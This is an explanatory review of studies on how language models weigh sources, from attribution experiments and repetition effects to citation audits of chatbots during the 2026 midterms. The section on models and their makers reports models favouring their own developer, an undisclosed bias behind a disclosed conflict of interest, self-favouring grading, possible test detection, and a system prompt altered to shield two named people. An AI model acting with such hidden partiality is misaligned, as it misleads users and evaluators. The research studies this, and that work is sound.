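Loi designed a second study, *The Argument and the Letterhead* (2026), to avoid these problems. He preregistered it, publishing the plan before collecting the data. Each rating came from a separate request that included no earlier answers.

The study used six texts, two each on American AI policy, Germany's debt brake and Swiss nuclear energy. The two texts on each topic took opposite positions, and Loi presented both under the same pair of sources. He collected 2,976 usable ratings from five chat systems (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-6 Sol, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash) and from Jev, an automated evaluator with its own scoring rubric. He calculated 154 average scores from these, or about 19 ratings per score. He didn't test every system on every topic.

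The comparison of CODEPINK with College Republicans on a national-security argument comes from this study. The second text argued from civil rights, and GPT-6 Sol gave it almost the same rating under both names.

| Text | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Source gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The interaction is the amount by which the source gap changes from one text to the other:

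**interaction = (0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.280 − 0.021 = −0.301**

The security text scored 0.383 below the civil-rights text under CODEPINK's name, but only 0.082 below it under College Republicans' name. These gaps differ by 0.301, the same number as when the sources are compared first, so a researcher can describe the result as either a source gap that depends on the text or a text gap that depends on the source.

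Testing with only one of these texts would have been misleading. GPT-6 Sol seems to strongly prefer the conservative group to the anti-war group if we look only at the security text, but it seems to have no preference if we look only at the civil-rights text.

### What a fixed preference would look like

Suppose that a model's rating were the sum of a starting level *m*, an amount *q* for the quality of the text, and an amount *p* for how much the model likes the source:

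rating = *m* + *q*(text) + *p*(source)

To find the source gap on the security text, subtract College Republicans' rating from CODEPINK's. Both ratings contain the same *m* and the same *q*(security), so these cancel:

gap = *p*(CODEPINK) − *p*(College Republicans)

The text has dropped out of the formula, so the civil-rights text must give the same gap, and subtracting one gap from the other leaves an interaction of zero. A better text raises both of its ratings equally, and a stronger dislike of CODEPINK widens both gaps equally, so neither changes the interaction. The formula can produce −0.301 only with another term that depends on the combination of source and text.

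Researchers can separate the effect of a source from the effect of its text only if they swap the sources between the texts. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 4 model, found a large effect when an authoritative heading appeared above text written to match it. But the heading and the text always changed together, so the experiment couldn't show how much each contributed.

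The result also depends on the scale. If a model multiplied the score of every text from a distrusted source by 0.8, a text worth 0.9 would lose 0.18 and a text worth 0.5 would lose 0.10. That produces an interaction of 0.08, although the model applied the same discount to both texts. Loi therefore limits his conclusion to fixed additions and subtractions on the scale the models used. A proportional discount still can't explain GPT-6 Sol's ratings, because it would lower the stronger text's score the most, and CODEPINK lost nothing on that text.

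A model can have an interaction of zero and still be biased. If it scored everything from CODEPINK 0.20 lower, the gap would be the same on both texts, so the interaction would be zero. The interaction detects a reaction to the combination of source and argument, so a uniform bias against a source shows up only in the gaps themselves.

### Did the model treat the two groups alike?

Loi's preferred explanation is that the models' ratings depend on whether an argument fits the position expected of its source. An anti-war group wouldn't normally appeal to national security in this way, and GPT-6 Sol's written evaluation contained doubts about the attribution. Other models' ratings showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the argument for keeping the debt brake lower when it was attributed to Grüne Jugend, the youth wing of the German Greens, than when it was attributed to Junge Liberale,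 the FDP's youth organisation. An argument for nuclear power also received lower ratings when it was attributed to a Swiss energy foundation.

But fit alone doesn't explain the American figures. If GPT-6 Sol had penalised both groups equally for unexpected arguments and had no other preference, College Republicans should have scored about 0.28 below CODEPINK on the civil-rights text, but they scored only 0.02 below. The model may also have favoured College Republicans in general. They averaged 0.68 over both texts, compared with 0.55 for CODEPINK, and a preference of that size would nearly cancel a penalty for the civil-rights argument. Alternatively, a civil-rights argument may be less surprising from young Republicans than a security argument is from an anti-war group. The four averages are consistent with both explanations, but only the first involves unequal treatment.

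Loi's preregistered study had no unattributed baseline, so it can't separate a penalty for one group from a bonus for the other. For the same reason, it can't test whether models ever rate a statement higher when it goes against the source's interest, as Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to do for Lindner.

Other differences between the sources matter too. Besides what they would be expected to argue, CODEPINK and College Republicans differ in how well known they are, what they specialise in and how credible the model considers them. Loi didn't vary these factors separately. After collecting the data, he chose written evaluations from five pairs of sources to read, and he treats these only as clues to the cause.

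Even a large interaction doesn't prove that a model made a mistake, since a group may know more about one subject than another. But Loi asked for a rating of the argument's strength, so a model that lowers its rating because the author seems unreliable should identify which part of the argument depends on the author's reliability.

### Where the pattern is weaker or different

Loi uses an interaction of 0.05 in either direction as a rough threshold for a noticeable effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each exceeded it in at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and Jev stayed below it for every pair of sources he tried with them. Loi cautions that this doesn't prove they ignore sources, because they may have smaller interactions, or a constant preference that this test can't detect. Jev also returns no written assessment that could be searched for doubts about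 the author.

The 0.05 mark is a threshold for effect size, not statistical significance. Loi made 41 comparisons, so a model with noisy ratings could fairly easily pass the mark at least once by chance. An interaction of 0.301 on a scale from 0 to 1 is much harder to dismiss. Other researchers can check the public plan, texts and tables of averages, but the individual responses are in a private archive.

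A simple rule about political sides can't explain one of Loi's comparisons on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before collecting the data, Loi assigned the far-right party AfD and Junge Liberale to the same side of the debt-brake debate. If the model lowered every source's rating by the same amount for abandoning its side, the gap between these two would be the same on the text that argued against their side as on the other text. Instead, the gap differed between the two texts.

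The model may have had a more detailed idea of each party's economic views than Loi's two categories allowed, or it may have found the AfD less believable on one argument than on the other for reasons unrelated to the debt brake. Either way, an audit that only labels sources "left" and "right" would miss what the model was responding to. Loi therefore draws no conclusion about whether models treat left-wing or right-wing sources worse in general.

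### Users who argue from the left and the right

A chatbot's user is also a source. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models accept arguments more readily from users on one political side than the other. The study used three Qwen models from Alibaba and one Llama model from Meta, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial chatbots.

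They first rebuilt 5,376 debates from Debate.org, a site where people argued opposite sides of a question and readers voted on the winner. A model took the opponent's place and answered the user's original arguments, which were lightly edited to address the model. Other models then judged whether each answer accepted the user's argument. After adjusting for factors such as apparent expertise and how far the user's position was from the model's own, arguments from left-leaning users were 7.6 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those from right-leaning users.

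The preference persisted when models saw both sides of a debate in one conversation. They preferred the left-leaning participant in 61 percent of the eligible comparisons and the right-leaning one in 33 percent. Human voters divided wins more evenly across the political spectrum. The models agreed with the voters' choice of winner only 57 percent of the time, so they weren't just favouring the debaters that people found more persuasive.

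Real debaters choose their own topics and positions, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is reacting to the user or to the conclusion the user argues for. The researchers therefore had models play users with assigned politics and argue about the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, an online political questionnaire. Each kind of user argued both the progressive and the conservative side of every statement. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it would burden workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it because it would extend the power of the state.

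Acceptance after five turns depended on both the position and the user. The last column shows the left-leaning user's odds of acceptance divided by the radical-right user's.

| Position defended | Left-leaning user | Radical-right user | Difference | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 80.1% | 45.9% | 34.2 points | 4.7 |
| Conservative | 37.0% | 10.8% | 26.2 points | 4.9 |

The gap between the two users is 8 percentage points larger for progressive positions than for conservative ones. In odds, this interaction almost disappears, because the left-leaning user has nearly the same advantage in both rows. The figures therefore fit a steady preference for the left-leaning user, combined with a separate preference for progressive conclusions. They don't resemble GPT-6 Sol's reaction to CODEPINK. If the models had mainly penalised users for taking unexpected positions, the radical-right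 user should have done better than the left-leaning one when defending a conservative position.

The experiment with assigned positions also shows how much a test can exaggerate the effect of the speaker when speakers choose what to argue. When the simulated users took whichever side suited their politics, the adjusted acceptance rate was 36.5 points higher for left-leaning users than for ordinary right-leaning ones. With assigned positions, the difference was 13.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 11.6 to 15.7).

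However, those 13.6 points don't measure the effect of the source alone, because the models inferred a user's politics from the arguments, which appealed to different values and used different words. The models may have found an appeal to workers' interests more convincing than an appeal to limited government without forming any view of the user. Human annotators checked a sample of the arguments for comparable quality, but the arguments could still have differed in ways that mattered to the models. Attributing the same argument to users who differ only in a stated affiliation would isolate the effect of the user, as Loi's design does for organisations.

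The preference was also easy to change. Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on political articles about the same topics from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia made by Elon Musk's company xAI. After adjustment, the Wikipedia version accepted arguments from left-leaning users 13.1 points more often than those from right-leaning users, while the Grokipedia version favored right-leaning users by 1.2 points. For the larger Qwen3-32B, training on Grokipedia instead of Wikipedia reduced the left-leaning users' advantage from 8.6 points to 0.1.

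## How models treat companies, governments, campaign groups and individuals

Most of the experiments described so far compare news outlets or political groups, but chatbots also read company reports, government registers, campaign pages and posts by private individuals. Researchers have tested how models rank governments, newspapers and individuals, and whether models are more lenient toward the companies that made them. Researchers have hardly studied trade associations, campaign groups or funding disclosures, so nobody knows yet whether models treat corporate and activist sources alike.

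### Invented sources and invented facts

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, all dating from 2024 and early 2025. To stop the models from relying on what they already knew, the researchers invented people, buildings, products and events, and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. In one pair, two tables describe a woman called Sarah Kim and disagree only about her date of birth. The model sees both and has to pick a date.

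The researchers ran each pair without naming any source, then ran it again with a source named above each table. Their measure is the change in the probability that the model gives to the answer in table A:

**source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A with no sources named)**

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the first date listed for Kim when the tables have no source labels. If this rises to 0.75 when table A is attributed to a civil registry and table B to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 0.20. Subtracting the 0.55 removes any bias toward that date or toward whichever table comes first. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders.

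The sources were invented too. They included government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", local newspapers, people with ordinary names, and usernames such as @GrantedMortal7505. Every model preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available", even when the source was a random username. When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked governments first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users below both. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to either kind of individual.

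The models also tended to believe newspapers with higher circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made only a small difference.

Models' stated opinions only partly matched these choices. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons across models and kinds of source, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction.

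The researchers also tested the models with no sources named and "Can't be answered" as an added option. Nothing in the tables could settle the question, but nine of the 13 models gave that option an average probability of 20 percent or less.

The study's design doesn't support reading the ranking as general trust in the state, because the researchers matched each government agency to the kind of thing in question. For example, the source for a person's date of birth was a civil registry, which is a better place to look that up than a local newspaper. The same models might not rank a ministry above a newspaper on the ministry's own failures. Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking is right in every context, since lobbyists can capture institutions and individuals sometimes know better.

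### Repetition can outweigh the source

The models' ranking of sources no longer held when the lower-ranked source repeated its claim. Schuster and colleagues paired a government table with a conflicting claim from social media, and presented that claim in three ways. The table below shows how much each presentation changed the models' preferences from what they were without it.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift (percentage points) |
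|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

A date is better supported when two people report it independently, but not when one person repeats it. The models mostly responded to the number of copies, which is almost the reverse of what a sensible judge would do. With either kind of repeated table, all of them sided with social media over the government.

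If a model rates repeated claims as more credible, it may not treat sources equally, because some organisations can publish far more than others. A company whose press release appears on forty websites, or a campaign whose supporters all post the same paragraph, could gain credibility without providing new evidence. The model might apply the same standard to every source and still favour whoever has the larger publicity budget.

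Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better. The researchers used two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They left one copy, the teacher, unchanged and trained the other, the student, to minimise this quantity:

**loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)**

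D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two copies give the same probabilities. The larger term trains the student to answer as if it had seen each table once, and the smaller term keeps its other answers close to the teacher's.

The training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the tests used governments and social media users. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government sources were compared with social media users. When a government source was compared with no source, the effect fell from 45.9 points to about 9.6, but the model's original preference for the government source also weakened, from 29.6 points to 21.5. The remedy keeps a model closer to its existing ranking of sources, so it would also preserve an unfair ranking.

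### What discount a financial interest deserves

Unlike a civil registry recording a date of birth, a company usually gains from what it publishes. The best measurements of how much this matters come from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

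Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence moderate for results and low for conclusions.

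The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they randomised patients or handled dropouts. The sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, meaning that people in the trial didn't know who was getting which treatment. A judge who ignored the funder and checked only these standard points would miss whatever caused the difference in findings, which is a strong argument against always ignoring the source.

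But the 1.27 figure isn't itself a discount. In the invented example below, an independent study has a 0.80 chance of a favourable result if the drug works and a 0.20 chance if it doesn't. Half of the drugs in independent studies work, so half of those studies are favourable. Sponsored studies are favourable 1.27 times as often, and the table shows two possible reasons.

| Study | Drugs that work | Favourable if the drug works | Favourable if it doesn't | Belief after a favourable result |
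|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Sponsored, with biased studies | 50% | 0.80 | 0.47 | 63% |
| Sponsored, with better drugs | 72.5% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 91% |

A reader should believe a favourable result less if sponsors' studies make ineffective drugs look good, but slightly more if sponsors pay only for trials of promising drugs. The reviewers concluded that the sponsored studies were biased. They also found that these studies' conclusions matched their results less often than other studies' did (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98), which is hard to explain by better drugs. Anyone judging a sponsored study therefore has most reason to distrust its stated conclusions, and should read the figures instead.

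The pattern continues in newer research. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92 percent of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those funded jointly by industry and others. The pattern may be stronger in food research. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, in which the odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had funded the research.

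### How doctors react to the funder's name

In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. They varied each trial's quality and whether the summary named a drug company as funder, the National Institutes of Health, or nobody. According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors had more confidence in the better trials, but less in those funded by industry, whatever the trial's quality.

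Kesselheim and colleagues found this worrying. In a passage quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), they argue that a trial's rigour, not its funding disclosure, should be "a primary determinant of its credibility". Judging by its title, a commentary on NEJM's own blog, *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), disagrees. The Cochrane results partly support the sceptics, because two trials that are equally rigorous on the usual criteria may still deserve different levels of trust. But the results don't show that the doctors discounted by the right amount.

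Other doctors have reacted differently. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports a similar experiment with Dutch psychiatrists, in which disclosing industry funding had no detectable effect on how reliable they thought a trial was. A three-arm experiment with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence of a large effect either. A researcher testing whether a model discounts industry funding "as doctors do" would first have to choose which group of doctors to compare it with.

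### Distortion in the service of a cause

People who want to protect the public can distort evidence too. In *White hat bias* (2009), Mark Cope and David Allison used this term for distortion that serves ends people may see as righteous. Lusk explains in *Do Scientists Mislead?* that Cope and Allison tested for it by checking how other papers described two studies of soft drinks and body weight. Each study had both statistically significant and non-significant results, so later writers could pick the ones they liked.

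Fewer than a third of those papers reported the overall findings accurately, and more than two-thirds exaggerated the case against sugary drinks. These figures come from the American Beverage Association's *top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles*. The association represents drinks companies, so its endorsement adds little to the figures' credibility, but anyone can check them against the published paper.

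Later examples are mixed. Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* describes a paper that linked vaping to heart attacks, many of which had happened years before the patients started vaping. The journal later retracted the paper. The same entry cites an analysis of 437 articles that mentioned a trial of remdesivir, a Covid-19 drug. About 56 percent reported only the benefits and 6 percent only the harms. However, this imbalance favours a drug company's product, and the entry notes that ordinary optimism may have contributed.

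The evidence on sponsorship is much stronger than the evidence on white hat bias. It comes from thousands of trials with a comparison group, and researchers can identify sponsorship because most papers name their funder. The evidence on white hat bias consists mainly of case studies and counts of misleading citations, and researchers usually have to infer the motive. There is no estimate comparable to Cochrane's 1.27 for how much more often a campaign group's research favours its cause.

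That imbalance may partly reflect where researchers have looked. *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* argues that the field ignores bias when no company is involved. Commitment to a cause is also harder to classify than funding. In *Understanding the public voices and researchers speaking into the 5G narrative*, de Vocht and Albers (2024) sorted papers on the health effects of mobile networks by whether the authors reported links to industry or to campaigns, applying the same test to both. Critics accused them of labelling independent scientists as activists, which they deny.

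Company ties can also go undisclosed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed links to for-profit companies, including Meta. A model that relied on disclosures would have missed those links, but would have trusted a more candid group less because it disclosed its own.

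So a model has good reason to be wary of a drug trial funded by the drug's manufacturer. It has much weaker reason to be equally wary of an employers' federation's wage figures, because the Cochrane review covered only drugs and devices. It also has no good reason to assume that a campaign group's figures need no caution, since a shortage of studies isn't evidence of accuracy.

### Companies and campaigners: the missing tests

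There is no good published test of whether models discount claims from a trade association as much as claims from a campaign group with a similar record. The closest evidence is Loi's exploratory audit, in which Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same argument higher when it was attributed to a German employers' institute than to a union foundation, but his conversations were too flawed to measure the difference. Counts of how often chatbots cite company, campaign and government sites don't measure this discount, because a chatbot can cite a page without treating it as reliable.

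*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) came closest to testing how models treat funding disclosures. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and the researchers varied whether three of those sources revealed a personal stake. In one version, an analyst mentions that he built the forecasting model when he brought in the company under review. That is a much weaker signal than "the manufacturer paid for this study", and a reader could even take it as a sign of experience. The experiment was also about something else, so its main results average over the versions with and without disclosures.

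Those results are still relevant to corporate sources. When the analyst described a plausible method and added statistics, the models moved strongly towards his estimate. Mathematically impossible statistics had about 74 percent of the extra effect of valid ones, although the models could often spot the flaw when shown the claim alone. Any source that can write like a professional analyst would benefit from this, and large companies and well-funded institutes can usually do so more easily than a residents' group.

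Shopping agents provide a little more evidence. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites work by Allouah and colleagues showing that these agents respond differently to "sponsored" labels and to endorsements from the shopping platform. Some commercial signals evidently affect the agents, but choosing a product is a different task from judging a company's claims about it.

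### Whether models go easy on their makers

Researchers have thoroughly tested one corporate relationship, the one between a model and its developer. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 kinds of request, such as asking whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was to the company.

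Some companies have worse scandals than others, and some models are gentler about everyone, so comparing averages would have been unfair. The statistical model therefore adjusts for the story, the model that answered, the model that scored and the request. It then estimates how much more favourable a model becomes when the story is about its own maker, which is the same kind of interaction as in Loi's study. A value of 0 would mean no loyalty and 1 would mean total loyalty.

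| Maker | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were softer on their own makers, while models from the other three companies showed no such tendency. The tendency was about four times as strong in xAI's models as in OpenAI's. At each of the four companies, the newest model tested showed it least. That may be progress, or newer models may be better at detecting when they are being tested, a possibility Finke and Casper raise.

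The comparison measures each company's models against other companies' models. If rival companies' models were all too harsh on xAI, an accurate Grok would look biased in xAI's favor. The results show that models treat their own makers differently than other companies' models do, but not which account of a given scandal is right.

In one case the favouritism directly affected the choice of sources. Finke and Casper cite a statement by Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, about Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Someone had changed the prompt to make Grok refuse queries that brought up sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A rule that protects two named people is unequal treatment, whether or not those sources are accurate.

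In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested how models answer a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias on this question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Claude often disclosed a conflict of interest but rarely said that the conflict had affected its estimate, so a user who read the disclosure could still be misled.

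A grading experiment by Betley and colleagues is closer to a test of source evaluation. They gave coding agents a file of answers to grade, labelled as the work of different models, although a single model had written them all. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The researchers warn against using their tests to rank companies, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude and so were more likely to find its weaknesses.

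## Which sources deployed chatbots cite

Deployed chatbots find their own pages and cite a few of them, whereas in laboratory experiments researchers choose what a model reads. Researchers who audit chatbots' citations mostly find more left-leaning than right-leaning sites. But Google and Bing show the same tilt, and among partisan sites that imitate local newspapers, the left-leaning ones also published more material for a chatbot to find.

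### AI search compared with Google and Bing

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries through Google, Bing and six AI search services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot Search and Google's AI Mode. The AI services were 2025 versions, which are now old.

Most of the queries had little to do with politics. The researchers collected 13,112 keywords that were trending in the United States on Google and X in July and August 2025, then added 40,543 related questions that Google suggested and 2,281 controversial questions from Quora. Arts and entertainment made up 27 percent of the total and sports 17 percent.

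The AI services cited an average of 4.3 pages per response, while the traditional search engines returned 10.3 on their first page of results. Of all the sites in the study, 37 percent appeared only in AI responses and 38 percent appeared in both AI responses and traditional search results.

Zhang and colleagues scored the sites using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Its political scores run from −10 for the far left to +10 for the far right. They converted its factual-reporting ratings to the same range, with 10 for the most factual. About half of the ratings gave only a category, such as a level of bias, so for those they used the category's average score. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated only 9 percent of the sites that Bing returned and 29 percent of those that ChatGPT cited, with the other engines in between.

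All eight engines had mean and median political scores left of zero. Google and Bing don't use a chatbot to choose their results, so a bias specific to chatbots can't be the whole explanation. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews earlier audits that also found more left-leaning than right-leaning sources in Google's results, though the size of the gap varied with what people searched for.

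An engine could also end up left of zero by choosing sites with high reliability ratings, because the raters give left-leaning outlets higher scores on average. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that two versions of GPT-4o tended to cite left-leaning sites with high NewsGuard scores when they searched the web to check political claims. They cited PolitiFact most, which has a perfect NewsGuard score and leans left by the study's measure, but a fact-checking site is also an obvious choice for a model looking for a fact-check, whatever the site's politics.

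The credibility scores in the search comparison depend heavily on a few sites. Wikipedia accounted for 32 percent of the rated citations overall and 41 percent of Gemini's. It scored −0.9, just below the midpoint, which helps explain why Gemini had the lowest credibility of the eight engines. Bing had the highest, mainly because 28 percent of its rated results came from bing.com and 9 percent from cambridge.org, which both scored well. Neither result is good evidence of how an engine selects newspapers.

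Zhang and colleagues also averaged the political scores of the sites cited in each response, and called a response neutral if the average was 0. Only 16 percent of Grok's responses were neutral, the lowest share of any engine. This is an odd test of balance, because a response that cited one site at −8 and another at +8 would pass, while one that cited a single site at −0.5 would fail. The test also ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether Grok's responses leaned left or right. And 82 percent of Grok's responses cited no websites, so those that did are a small and possibly unusual group.

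Finally, the researchers trained a program to distinguish sites that only the AI services cited from sites that only Google or Bing returned, using each site's traffic, number of outgoing links, topic, political score and other features. Traffic and outgoing links influenced the predictions most, with the AI services favouring less popular sites and those with more links. The political score wasn't among the six most influential features, but most sites had no score, and the researchers filled the gaps with the average. A feature with so many identical values could hardly have had much influence, so this result is weak evidence that politics has little to do with how AI search differs from ordinary search.

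### Five models and the 2026 Senate races

For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five AI models one simple question about each of the 35 Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November 2026, the 18 days up to the American midterms. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model for each race and day. They also recorded what the models searched for, which most audits don't.

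The models searched for different things. Claude searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6 percent. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and concentrated on positions, while Grok searched for candidates, issues and voting procedures alike.

The citations differed even more. When two models answered the same question on the same day, they usually shared less than a tenth of their sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth to candidates' campaign sites. More than half of Claude's went to news, and much of the rest to Wikipedia and polls. It almost never cited campaign or government sites. The most cited news outlet was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok.

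Because the chatbots' sources overlap so little, a finding about one chatbot's sources can't be assumed to apply to the others. The mix of source types also doesn't show whether a chatbot favors one party. Campaign sites are partisan, but they are the best place to learn what a candidate promises. GPT would be applying one standard if it used each candidate's site for that candidate's own promises and neither site for the opponent's record. Its total number of campaign citations could be the same if they all came from one party.

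Miyazaki and Thompson also found that some models cited Kalshi, which runs a market for betting on events, more often than any site that averages polls. Kalshi earns money when people trade, so it has a commercial interest in voters using it to look up a candidate's chances. Its prices may still be informative, but a voter should know that they come from bets, not a survey.

Grok's frequent use of the *New York Times* is surprising for a chatbot with a conservative reputation, but its sources were different when it was asked about voting. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in which the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate. Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT chose the Democrat in 97 percent. Grok's search results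 included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39 percent of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23 percent. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia.

The search results are relevant to source selection, though the recommendations themselves concern slant in answers. A model asked for a single name may turn to voter guides that endorse someone, and those guides usually have a political leaning. Grok may also have selected a candidate before searching for support. OpenAI objected that the study used its developer interface, which doesn't reproduce what people see in ChatGPT. The same objection would apply to Grok if its public version searches differently.

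Counting sources by type or party doesn't measure their quality, which Forum AI tried to judge in a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with more than 3,100 questions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. That figure combines all three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how often source selection failed.

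### Partisan sites that look like local news

Some American political groups run websites that resemble local newspapers. Two such sites, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator, covered the state's 2026 Senate race. American Independent Media, whose sites lean left, is behind the first, and One Nation, which supports Republicans, is behind the second. Neither site's name shows its political ties, and The Alaska Independent's name closely resembles that of the Juneau Independent, a real local news outlet with no connection to it.

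NewsGuard tested how often chatbots cite partisan news sites. It asked seven chatbots election questions built around six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, and collected 168 answers. Its analysts published the results in *Politico* in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of the answers cited at least one of the partisan sites. In 7.7 percent of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

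| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site, out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval is 51 to 85 percent for ChatGPT and 15 to 49 percent for Grok, so those two probably differ, but the five in between can't be reliably ranked. The 48.2 percent figure also doesn't apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard chose its questions with these sites in mind.

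The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9 percent, which works out at 61 and 20 answers. These add up to the total of 81, so no answer cited both. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the three-to-one gap may not reflect political favouritism.

The chatbots were more even-handed about telling users who was behind a site, but this was unhelpful because only one of the 168 answers said that a site it cited was partisan. At least 60 of the 61 answers that cited a left-leaning site, and at least 19 of the 20 that cited a right-leaning one, therefore gave no warning.

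American Independent Media registered The Alaska Independent's web address on 30 May 2026, so a chatbot whose model finished training before then could not have learned the site's reputation from its training data. It would have had to look up who owned the site or judge it by its name and style, which the owners had chosen to resemble a newspaper's.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. It charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Pew Research Center, it is also launching its own news chatbot, which uses only sources NewsGuard rates as reliable. That makes it a competitor of the companies it tested. NewsGuard's analysts wrote the *Politico* article, and *Politico* didn't repeat the test. None of this makes the counts wrong, and other people can check whether a chatbot cites a particular site. A commercial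 interest could most easily influence the result through the choice of sites and questions.

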